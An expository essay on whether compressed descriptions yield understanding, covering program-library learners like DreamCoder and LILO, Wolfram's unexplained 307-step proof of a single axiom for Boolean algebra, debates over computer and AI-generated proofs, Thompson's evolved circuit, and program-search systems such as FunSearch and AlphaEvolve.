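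Some names tend to be used far more often than others. Wolfram (2018), in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, reports that the theorems in a large collection of mathematics papers follow Zipf's law almost perfectly: the nth most common theorem appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If 10,000 theorems followed this law exactly, the top 100 would account for 53% of all uses, but the next 900 would add only 23%. The first few names in a subject therefore help a great deal, and later ones help less and less.

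Naming parts of an expression can shorten it, but the shorter version is not always clearer. Wolfram shows that the general solution of a fourth-degree equation fills a large part of a page, and that naming its repeated parts makes it much easier to survey. But in the family-tree experiment described earlier, a name for "parent" made a definition much shorter without clearly helping the students.

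### Programs that build their own vocabulary

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, chooses names automatically. It starts with a few basic operations and a collection of problems, most of them in the form of example inputs and outputs, and repeats three stages:

1. It searches for short programs that solve the problems. A neural network estimates which operations are likely to help with each problem, and the search tries those first.
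2. It looks for patterns that the successful programs share. It adds a pattern to its library of operations if doing so reduces the length of the library plus the length of all the programs, rewritten to use it.
3. It invents new problems by running random programs made from the library. It then trains the network on these and on the problems it has already solved.

Programs can share a pattern that is hard to see. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Each stops if the list is empty, and otherwise changes the first number and does the same to the rest of the list. Their texts differ where one has "first + first" and the other has "first − 1". If we rewrite both expressions as "apply f to the first number", the programs match except for what f does. The shared part is an operation that applies any function to every element of a list,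 which programmers call "map". To find it, DreamCoder has to search about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting the programs, which it stores compactly in a graph with about a million nodes.

On list problems, DreamCoder gradually built an operation that finds the nth largest element. With this operation, a program can sort a list in one short line by picking out the nth largest element for each n. Written with only the original operations, the same program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. With its library, DreamCoder found the program in under ten minutes.

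In another test, DreamCoder began with arithmetic and general operations on lists and learned 93% of 60 physics formulas. It first built operations from vector algebra, such as the inner product, and later built a general form for inverse-square laws, which covers both gravity and the force between electric charges.

People recognise these operations as concepts partly because Ellis and colleagues chose the test problems, taking the physics formulas from study material for students. A library that compresses such problems will tend to contain human concepts, so the results don't show that the method would find readable concepts in programs picked at random.

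Two systems from 2023 improved the search for shared patterns. Stitch, by Matthew Bowers and colleagues, starts with a blank pattern and fills it in piece by piece. It abandons a partial pattern when no completion could save more code than the best pattern so far. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, and its libraries were about as good or better. The other, babble, by David Cao and colleagues, can use equations such as x + x = 2x to find a pattern even when programs express the same thing in different ways.

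None of these systems gives its operations names that mean anything to a person. LILO (Grand et al., 2024) adds such names. A language model writes programs from English descriptions, Stitch finds the patterns they share, and the model gives each pattern a name and a short explanation. LILO solved more complex problems than DreamCoder, including text-editing problems that depend on the concept of a vowel. A search that uses no knowledge of English would have to find a, e, i, o and u among the 65,780 possible sets of five letters. The names also helped the language model, which had trouble using unnamed operations.

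Later work on such libraries has had mixed results. In 2025 Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover, a system in which a language model proves theorems and saves lemmas for later proofs. They found no evidence that it reused the saved lemmas directly, and its advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared once they accounted for the computation used.

The same year, Ziga Kovacic, Ellis and colleagues studied how to reorganise separate programs around a shared library. In their tests, which included a study with people, description length was the best guide to which versions were preferable, so their method, Librarian, generates many versions and uses description length to choose between them. These results are better evidence for a link between compression and human judgement than a library that merely looks familiar. But people may prefer a version of a program without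 being able to predict or explain what it does.

### The invariance theorem

If a library can change how long a program is, one might worry that description length depends entirely on the language. For universal languages, the invariance theorem limits this dependence. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin each arrived at it in the 1960s. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest description of an object x in language A, and K_B(x) its length in language B. Then for every x,

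|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that runs any program written in B. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same limit with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

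Suppose c is 10,000 symbols. The choice of language then changes the length of a million-symbol description by at most 1%, but it might make a 20-symbol description 500 times as long. As with Feldman's formulas, the choice of language matters most for descriptions as short as the definitions people work with.

It follows that people can express any program in a universal language of their choice by adding a fixed amount of code. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the translation will be easier to understand, because the proof just puts an interpreter in front of the original program. For example, the two combinator rules fit on one line of the Wolfram Language, and anyone can use that line to run any combinator program there, but the program is still as hard to read as before.

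The counting argument given earlier also applies to better languages. A language's designer can only choose which things get short descriptions, and Wolfram chooses things that people often want to talk about.

### Where names stop helping

A name helps explain a program if people can draw conclusions from it without going back to the details. Wolfram therefore connects every useful abstraction with a pocket of reducibility. "Traffic jam" is such a name for a pattern in Rule 184. He suggests starting the same way with more complicated cellular automata, by naming recurring structures, although many details will not fit any of the names. This approach suits Rule 110 better than Rule 30, which doesn't seem to have such structures in its interior.

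The Wolfram Language has a name for running Rule 30. The expression `CellularAutomaton[30, {{1}, 0}, 5]` produces the six rows shown at the beginning, and changing the 5 to 1,000 runs the rule for 1,000 steps. Like the one-line program for the centre column mentioned earlier, the name makes the rule easier to run but doesn't add to what people know about the pattern.

Some patterns recur without anyone needing a name for them. Wolfram points out that people could invent words for all the detailed shapes of clouds but have never had much reason to. The same may be true of many patterns inside neural networks. A pattern that nobody cares about today may still get a name once someone finds a use for it.

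Names have worked better for a computation's inputs and outputs than for the steps in between. Wolfram has tried for decades to turn the raw record of a program's steps into a useful overview, and has never been satisfied with the results. His language had existed for 30 years before he found a reasonable way to represent even fairly simple machine-made proofs in it. A search for better notation in one such proof failed to make it understandable.

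Wolfram|Alpha gets around this difficulty when it helps students with integrals. It finds the answer with general methods that are efficient for a computer but unlike anything a student would do. If the student asks for the steps, it works out a separate solution using techniques taught in class, such as integration by parts. The student can then see why the answer is right, but not how the computer found it.

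## A machine proof that nobody has explained

For some results that computers have found, nobody has a second, readable solution like the ones Wolfram|Alpha gives students. In January 2000 Wolfram used a computer to show that one short equation is enough to derive all the laws of basic logic:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The proof currently takes 307 steps. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (January 2025), Wolfram writes that in a quarter of a century nobody, including him, has made much progress in understanding it. He challenges readers to explain it well enough that a person could follow and reproduce it, and might even feel like saying "aha!".

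### One axiom for logic

The dot stands for NAND, short for "not and". The value of a·b is false if a and b are both true, and true otherwise. NAND alone is enough to build the other basic operations:

| Operation | Written with NAND |
|---|---|
| not a | a·a |
| a and b | (a·b)·(a·b) |
| a or b | (a·a)·(b·b) |

The laws of these operations make up Boolean algebra, named after George Boole, who first treated logic as a kind of algebra in 1847. An axiom for Boolean algebra is complete if every equation true of NAND follows from it.

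We can easily see that Wolfram's equation is true of NAND. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 0·x is always 1, and 1·x is "not x".

- If c is 0, then (a·b)·c is 1. Since a·c is also 1, (a·c)·a is "not a", and a·(not a) is 1. The whole left side is therefore 1·1 = 0.
- If c is 1, then (a·b)·c is "a and b". Since a·c is "not a", (a·c)·a is 1, and a·1 is "not a". "A and b" and "not a" can't both be true, so their NAND is 1.

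Either way the left side equals c. This explains why the equation is true, but not why it is complete. To prove completeness, the computer derives from it three equations that the logician Henry Sheffer published in 1913. Logicians already knew that all of Boolean algebra follows from Sheffer's equations, so it also follows from the equation that implies them.

Mathematicians can explain why some single axiom exists. In 1973 Ranganathan Padmanabhan and Robert Quackenbush gave a method for combining several axioms into one, which works for Boolean algebra and many other systems. In *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (2002), McCune, Veroff and colleagues note that the method usually gives enormous equations, sometimes with tens of millions of symbols. Before 2000 the shortest known single axiom for NAND had 105 symbols. Wolfram's has 15, counting letters, dots and the equals sign, so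 the puzzle is why such a short equation is enough.

He found it by going through possible axioms in order of size. Wolfram tested 288,684 equations with six dots, and 25 passed. Of these, his theorem prover could show that two were complete. The other one is

(a·((b·a)·a))·(b·(c·a)) = b.

Wolfram sent the 25 candidates to William McCune's group at Argonne National Laboratory, which published proofs that both equations are complete. It is unclear who proved what first. In *Boolean Algebra/Simplicity*, Szudzik (2018) withdrew an earlier statement that Robert Veroff, not Wolfram, had proved the axiom. In the online discussion *A single axiom for Boolean algebra* (Burris, 2025), the physicist Bruno Le Floch replies that Wolfram gave no reproducible account of how he ruled out the other candidates.

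McCune and colleagues also proved that no single axiom for NAND is shorter, and this proof is easier to explain. A computer search narrowed the shorter candidates to eight equations. All eight hold for a certain table of a·b with four values instead of two, but the laws of logic fail for that table, so they can't follow from any of the eight. A person can check the table by hand, although the search still needs a computer.

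### How the prover derives a lemma

A theorem prover starts from the axiom and combines equations in pairs to get new ones, called lemmas. The simplest way to combine two equations is substitution. For example, if one equation is x·y = y·x, the prover can replace a·b with b·a anywhere in the other.

In the other method, which Wolfram calls bisubstitution, the prover also fills in the variables of the equation it is changing. McCune and colleagues print a complete proof for the second axiom, and one short passage of it uses both methods. By that point, the prover has derived two lemmas:

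- Lemma 1: x·((x·y)·(z·y)) = x·y
- Lemma 2: a·((b·a)·a) = b·a

It then continues as follows:

1. The part (x·y)·(z·y) of Lemma 1 has a similar shape to the left side of the axiom, (a·((b·a)·a))·(b·(c·a)). The two become identical if x is a, z is b, y is (b·a)·a and c is b·a.
2. With these choices, Lemma 1 becomes a·[(a·((b·a)·a))·(b·((b·a)·a))] = a·((b·a)·a).
3. By the axiom, the part in square brackets equals b. So a·b = a·((b·a)·a).
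4. By Lemma 2, the right side equals b·a. So a·b = b·a.

The last line is the commutative law, which means the order of a and b doesn't matter. Anyone can check these steps by hand. But the choice of (b·a)·a for y comes only from making the shapes of two expressions match, and someone trying to prove the commutative law would have no obvious reason to choose it.

The prover's main difficulty is the number of possible lemmas. For the first two rounds with his own axiom, Wolfram counts these:

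| Method | New lemmas | Used in the proof of a·b = b·a |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution, first round | 16 | 0 |
| Bisubstitution, first round | 24 | 4 |
| Substitution, second round | 5,062 | 0 |
| Bisubstitution, second round | 31,431 | 13 |

Later in the search, the prover has just over a million candidate lemmas in store at once.

### How long the proof is

Proving a·b = b·a takes 104 of the 307 steps. The lemmas mostly get longer at first and then shorter. The longest lemma in the full proof has about 60 symbols, four times as many as the axiom.

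One can also "unroll" a proof by replacing each lemma with its own proof until only the axiom is left. The proof then becomes a single path of 83,314 steps from a·b to b·a, and each step applies the axiom to part of the current expression. Near the midpoint, the expression reaches a size of 63,245.

The lemmas therefore make the proof about 800 times shorter. This is excellent compression, but people can't reason with the lemmas the way they reason with a concept like "traffic jam". The commutative law is the only one Wolfram recognises among the lemmas that lead directly to the most others.

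These figures describe the proofs that one program finds, and much shorter ones may exist. Wolfram tested his prover on the 5,062 lemmas he knew were two substitutions away from the axiom. It most often needed four steps, and in one case 15. McCune and colleagues used special methods to shorten their proof for the second axiom. The shortened proof reaches the commutative law on its 20th line and all three of Sheffer's equations by its 66th, and they suspect that even shorter proofs exist. The comparison is rough because the two axioms and the ways of counting steps differ. A shorter proof would not necessarily be an explanation, since those 20 lines still consist entirely of matching shapes.

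### Attempts to make the proof readable

Wolfram first looked for better notation. Reading the proof is a little like reading a microprocessor's wiring one logic gate at a time, so names for larger pieces might help. He listed the expressions that occur most often in the lemmas, but found that naming them would not shorten the proof much or make it clearer. He also looked for recurring patterns in how lemmas depend on one another that could serve as larger standard steps, but the patterns were too varied.

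People can often follow a long human proof because it uses theorems they already know. To find lemmas that could serve the same purpose in machine proofs, Wolfram had the prover derive 1,341 small theorems about NAND from his axiom. The proofs use about 200,000 lemmas, but only about 1,200 different ones, and 49 occur in every proof. These 49 are natural candidates for names, but many are long. The prover derives them by applying the axiom to itself at the start of each proof, and later steps don't use them in any uniform way. When Wolfram added all 49 as extra axioms, the proof of a·b = b·a fell from 104 steps to 51 lemmas. The shorter proof was no easier to understand, and unrolling it still gave 5,013 steps.

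Adding a few simpler lemmas worked better. One theorem's proof takes 56 steps from the original axiom, 18 with the commutative law as an extra axiom, and 9 with one more lemma. Wolfram found even the nine steps remarkably hard to follow, especially those that use bisubstitution. He could also have named whole chunks of the proof and memorized them, as medieval students memorized "Barbara" and "Celarent" as names for forms of argument. But this would be pointless unless the chunks were useful elsewhere.

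Wolfram also looked at which operations satisfy each lemma, hoping this would show what the proof was doing at each stage. An operation on two values has 16 possible tables. Wolfram's axiom fits only two of them, NAND and the closely related NOR ("not or"), while the commutative law fits eight. The sets of tables that fit the lemmas turned out to be complicated and had no obvious relation to one another.

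Wolfram then considered whether a more abstract theory could replace the details. Algebraists solve some cubic equations by introducing complex numbers that cancel out at the end, even when all the solutions are real. Something similar might shorten the path from the axiom to Sheffer's equations. He has no candidate for such a theory. He adds that it would have to apply to many proofs, because otherwise someone could define a single symbol to mean "this whole proof" and claim success.

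Finally, he asked language models. A typical answer assumed that (a·b)·c always equals a·(b·c), which is false for NAND because (1·1)·0 is 1 but 1·(1·0) is 0. When he gave a model the finished proof and asked for an explanation, it wrote a reasonable introduction but could not explain the details. He also asked several models whether the lemmas appear elsewhere in mathematics. They suggested several areas of algebra, but none seemed to fit, and some of the lemmas they discussed were not in the proof.

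Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. The online discussion that Burris started covers credit for the axiom and the consequences of similar equations, but includes no readable proof. Nobody seems to have published a test of 2026 language models on this proof either. The failures Wolfram reports are poor evidence about these newer models. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that models became able to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

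### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,936 arrangements of countries and had a computer check each one (Yu and Jia, *Truth Without Comprehension*, 2025). Every map contains at least one of these arrangements, and none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. People can understand this strategy, but nobody can check all the computer's work by hand.

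In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Until then, he wrote, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read through it and be convinced. Anyone who accepts the theorem also relies on evidence that the computer and its program worked correctly, which is the kind of evidence an experiment gives. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, even if people have better grounds for trusting computers.

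Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. If computers give people another way to check proofs, the concept of proof can stay the same. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that mathematicians had always relied on such evidence, such as when they trusted a long hand calculation.

Nobody can explain the proof of Wolfram's axiom, a problem that Tymoczko's standard of surveyability doesn't capture. The proof meets that standard because a patient reader could check every step of its first printed version, which filled two pages of *A New Kind of Science* in tiny type.

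The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their method was simple. They divided the possible colourings into groups and showed that no group contains one that works. But the proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia report that checking it still takes a computing cluster about two days. Even someone who could read the whole proof would not learn why colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

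The Robbins problem is a more hopeful case. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough for Boolean algebra. As *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts, Steve Winker proved by hand that it was enough to show that some x and y satisfy "x or y = x". McCune's prover EQP derived this in 1996. People had already explained most of the argument, and the machine filled one gap. Bernd Dahn and Louis Kauffman later rewrote the machine's part in forms people could follow. This shows that people can sometimes make sense of a prover's output, but EQP's proof was much shorter than the one for Wolfram's axiom.

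### Proofs written by AI

Language models learn from mathematics written by people, so they tend to use human concepts and standard techniques. Wolfram blames this tendency for the wrong proofs he got, but it may also make correct ones easier to read. In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made solution to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning* reports that people who had read the proof adapted its central technique and settled another well-known conjecture a week later. Their use of the technique on a different problem is good evidence that they understood the proof.

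In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. Reading one a day would take a mathematician almost two years. The next month, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The announcement is four pages long, and the Lean proof has 17 million lines. Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* reports that software has verified the proof, but final acceptance by mathematicians will take longer.

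After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to read the definitions used in the formal statement to confirm that it means what mathematicians intended. They also have to trust the software. Yu and Jia mention a bug in Coq in the early 2010s that briefly let it accept false theorems. Running a second, independent checker reduces this risk, and McCune and colleagues did so for their proofs about NAND. But even very reliable checking establishes only that a result is true.

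Mathematicians disagree about how much of a proof's value this leaves out. Burris asks how much weight a result deserves, and how much credit its author deserves, if only a theorem prover has derived it and nobody has verified it in Lean. So for him, formal checking would remove at least part of the doubt. According to Alberto's summary in *Millennium Pastimes*, the mathematician Terence Tao worries that working on a problem changes the mathematician, and that much of a proof's value disappears if nobody has to do this work. A readable proof would not fully restore that value, because its readers would still have skipped the search.

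In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem from his own research that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. Proving it was easier than developing concepts in which he could state it simply. Wolfram's axiom, by contrast, is easy to state and has a complete proof, but nobody has found concepts that make sense of the proof.

Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to spend more time interpreting and explaining what AI produces. They propose that universities judge candidates by talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers, since a paper no longer shows that its author understands the subject. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, agrees with an emerging view that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it came from AI. But he points out that hiring committees have long used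 publications to measure ability, and that this measure will need to be replaced.

### Requiring a readable version

Yu and Jia propose a rule that every proof must have a version people can understand. Each person or program that wants to verify a proof has a budget β for time and effort, and a tolerance δ for lost meaning. For every proof P, there must then be a version P′ that this verifier accepts, with

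cost(P′) ≤ β and D(P, P′) ≤ δ,

where D measures how far the meaning of P′ departs from that of P. A reader might get the main argument in full, with a short code in place of each omitted part. The code is computed from the omitted text, so any later change to that text would be noticeable.

This would help people check a huge proof in pieces, but the codes don't explain what they replace. The rule also depends on D, and Yu and Jia acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure lost meaning. For Wolfram's axiom, the sentence "307 substitutions lead from the axiom to Sheffer's equations" is accurate and takes almost no effort to read, but whether it counts as a readable version depends on how one defines D and how large δ may be. A rule also can't create an explanation. Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may have no version that is both faithful and within human limits, and that mathematics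 might then split into a part people can understand and a part they can't.

### Whether every truth has an explanation

Many mathematicians would expect someone to explain Wolfram's axiom eventually. Yu and Jia describe an optimistic view that a large enough collection of formal proofs may lead people to new concepts. Its supporters point out that scientists used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. But the early users of calculus already had useful concepts, which people still lack for Wolfram's axiom even though they have a proof.

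Wolfram grants that mathematicians have usually found suitable abstractions, sometimes after centuries. He suspects this record is misleading, because mathematicians tend to lose interest in areas where no abstractions turn up. He thinks the theorem probably "just happens to be true". He compares it with a set of cellular automata whose patterns all die out after exactly 100 steps. For most of them, he can give no reason except that this happens when the rule is run. He expects computational irreducibility to make some proofs unavoidably long, and thinks the proof of his axiom is probably one of them.

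His case is plausible partly because he found the axiom by testing hundreds of thousands of equations, and among that many, a few may pass without any deeper reason. Logicians have also shown that some theorems have only very long proofs in a given system. But nobody has shown that this theorem is one of them, and the prover tends to take twice as many steps as necessary, which is a reason for caution. Wolfram himself was more hopeful in 2002. Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* says that machine proofs are hard to read largely because they lack the higher-level constructs of human ones. It says this is partly inevitable, but that more accessible proofs are likely in specific areas if each step may involve a sophisticated computation.

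An explanation could also show directly that every structure satisfying Wolfram's axiom is a Boolean algebra, rather than give a better chain of substitutions. This would be enough, because Garrett Birkhoff proved that an equation follows from certain axioms by substitution exactly when it holds in every structure that satisfies them. Burris gives an argument of this kind for the operation "and" and three of its laws. He defines "a is below b" to mean that "a and b" equals a, and uses this ordering to show that every structure satisfying the laws is built from copies of the familiar one with two values. The ordering is a concept people already have, and the argument takes less than a page. Nobody seems to have found a similar argument for Wolfram's axiom.

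A good explanation would also have to distinguish the axiom from equations that look almost the same. Swapping two letters at the end of the second axiom gives

(a·((b·a)·a))·(b·(a·c)) = b,

which is also true of NAND. McCune and colleagues could not determine whether this equation is complete, while Wolfram reports that only two of his 25 candidates are, and this is not one of them. If he is right, someone may be able to show why it fails with a single table, as McCune and colleagues did for the shorter equations. The only known reason that the original succeeds is the derivation itself.

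## Programs found by search and evolution

Wolfram found his axiom by testing equations and keeping the ones that worked. Engineers can search for circuits and programs in the same way. A human designer usually divides a system into parts with separate jobs, because otherwise nobody could reason about it while building it. An automatic search doesn't need to do this. If it selects only for results, the system it finds may have parts that a person can name only by luck or because something else in the set-up favours such parts.

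### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that tells two tones apart. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be rewired by writing to its memory, and restricted the search to a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Eighteen bits specify what each cell does and where its signals go, so a whole circuit takes 1,800 bits, and the number of possible circuits has 542 digits.

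The tones were square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. This would be easy with a clock or an external timing component, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to measure. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes the search:

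1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score is the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged. Make 49 new ones from parents chosen by rank, often by splicing two together, and flip about 2.7 bits in each.
4. Repeat with the new strings.

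After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding the outputs of more and more cells constant for as long as the circuit kept working. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. The circuit worked much worse when he held the output of one of these cells constant, although that output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

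The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by 7%, and it had to evolve for another 100 generations to perform perfectly again.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. They drew the cells as ordinary logic gates and found three parts. Whenever the input is high, the first two parts stop all activity within 20 nanoseconds, and the third holds the output steady. When the input drops, the first part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds. One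 clue came from an ancestor of the circuit, whose output visibly oscillated at one of two speeds after each pulse. The unconnected cells lie along the wires leading out of the first part and seem to fine-tune the delays there.

Thompson and Layzell could not find out how the circuit retains the length of a pulse while nothing in it is active. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They guessed that some part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge. They could still conclude that the circuit was unlikely to go wrong after long use, because every pulse resets it. Even this circuit had parts with names, such as an oscillator and a delay, but the part they could not explain was a physical effect that a description in terms of logic gates leaves out. The search could use that effect because it tested circuits on a real chip.

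### Wolfram's rule arrays

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) studies a similar kind of search without the physics. It uses "rule arrays", which are like cellular automata except that the rule, usually one of two, can change from cell to cell and from step to step. The choice of rules plays the role of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose each position in an array uses either Rule 4 or Rule 146, and the goal is a pattern that starts from one black cell and lasts exactly 50 steps. Under Rule 4, a lone black cell stays black and the other cells stay white. Under Rule 146, a lone black cell turns white, while a white cell with exactly one black neighbour turns black. An easy solution is to use Rule 4 everywhere except directly below the black cell in row 50, where Rule 146 ends the pattern. This solution is easy to understand, but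 random changes to the array rarely lead to it. They usually lead to patterns that spread and change shape in a complicated way and then happen to die out at the right time.

Wolfram also evolved an array to compute a function f whose value jumps between 0 and 1:

1. The position of a single black cell in the top row stands for x. The position of the black cell in the bottom row should stand for f(x).
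2. A list of training examples gives the correct final position for each starting position.
3. Pick one place in the array at random and switch its rule.
4. Run the array on all the examples. Keep the change unless the total error has gone up.
5. Go back to step 3. Wolfram made 50,000 such changes.

The fourth step keeps changes that leave the error the same, and these can later combine with another change to reduce it. When Wolfram instead made whichever single change reduced the error most, the search nearly always got stuck.

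The finished array came close to computing f. Other runs gave different arrays, almost all accurate, but Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in any of them. He also tried every possible top row, including those with several black cells. The bottom row was most often empty, and the next most common results were the correct positions for 0 and 1. Small changes to the top row sometimes changed the answer, with no simple pattern.

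Wolfram concludes that training picks out some computation rather than building a mechanism. The computation is typically irreducible, he says, and happens to give the right results. He compares this to building a wall from stones that are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. He doubts that machine learning would be as successful if its products had to be understandable.

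### Objections to Wolfram's reading

These experiments are good evidence that a search can succeed without producing anything readable, but weaker evidence that success depends on irreducibility, which Wolfram has not proved for any of the arrays. Some of the tasks are also tiny. One was to compute the table of Rule 30, which has only eight cases. The smallest arrays that do this show no obvious structure, but Wolfram built a readable one by writing the table as a formula in AND and XOR and laying it out step by step. The readable array is considerably larger than the evolved ones, but it shows that the task doesn't require an unreadable solution.

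Wolfram also judges the arrays mainly by how they look. Thompson's circuit looked just as chaotic until he and Layzell held cells constant, varied the input and studied its ancestors. Wolfram mapped which single changes would affect an array's result, but did not try to divide the arrays into parts with different functions.

Rule arrays also differ from practical neural networks in leaving little room for reuse, since each place has its own rule and uses it once per run. Training a practical network adjusts all the weights together, in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and the result can have reusable structure. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network treats each number as an angle and combines the angles using identities from school trigonometry. It uses the same five frequencies of rotation for all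 12,769 possible sums. This is evidence against the claim that training typically finds no identifiable mechanism, though one network with a mathematical task doesn't show that large networks are readable throughout.

Wolfram's own results vary in how readable they are. To make a pattern last a fixed number of steps, he started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful change. This search was slow but found what he calls a very "mechanical" solution. The readability of a solution therefore depends partly on the search method and the starting point.

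### Symbolic regression

Another approach is to search only among things that people can read. Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits a set of measurements. The user chooses the building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and square roots, and a program combines them, often by mutation and selection. A typical score to minimise is

error + λ × length,

where the length counts the symbols in the formula and λ sets how much accuracy one extra symbol must buy.

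Suppose the data are the distances of three planets from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and the time each takes to go round it:

| Planet | Distance a | Years T |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 |

A quadratic formula with three adjustable numbers can fit all three planets exactly. Kepler's third law, T = a√a, fits them almost as well and is much shorter, so it scores better unless λ is very small. For Neptune, at a distance of 30.07, the quadratic gives about 201 years, while Kepler's law gives the correct 165.

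In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested their program AI Feynman on 100 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all of them, while an older program recovered 71. Like DreamCoder's physics problems, these formulas came from teaching material, so the test gives little evidence of how AI Feynman would perform on data from processes with no short formula.

A readable formula can also be wrong. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* compares how neural networks and formulas built from standard functions continue a simple wave. The formulas were easier to state but, like the networks, had trouble predicting values beyond the data.

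### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language models have made it practical to search among ordinary computer programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) presents FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. The user writes a program with one function missing and a second program that scores the results. A language model reads some of the best versions of the function so far and writes a new one. FunSearch runs and scores the new version, and stores it if it works. When choosing versions to show the model, it favours high scores and, among versions with equal results, short ones.

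One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem. Each point has n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest previously known cap set had 496. FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can change hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch changed 10 to 20. It also needs only thousands of samples from the language model, compared with millions for FunSearch. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution for most and improved on it for several.

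Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs favours simple and structured objects. Suppose we want a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. The best solution, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description. If we search by adding and removing links one at a time, we can get stuck at one of many worse networks that probably have no short description. A search among short programs would rarely find these worse networks.

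However, AlphaEvolve does not always search for a program that describes the solution. Georgiev and colleagues use it in two ways:

- In "generalizer mode", the program must build a solution for any size of the problem. They score it on many sizes.
- In "search mode", the program is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far.

Search mode is better at finding good objects for one fixed size. People can study the final object itself, even though it may come from a chain of specialised search programs, which Georgiev and colleagues say are not easy to interpret.

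Many similar systems have followed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four of them: OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. The most common edit was adjusting numerical constants. Structural changes were more likely to improve a program's score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

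Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their constants, with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final result. Much of the later progress in these runs therefore came from better constants, which give a reader no new concept to learn. The runs had only 100 steps each, and longer runs might produce more new ideas.

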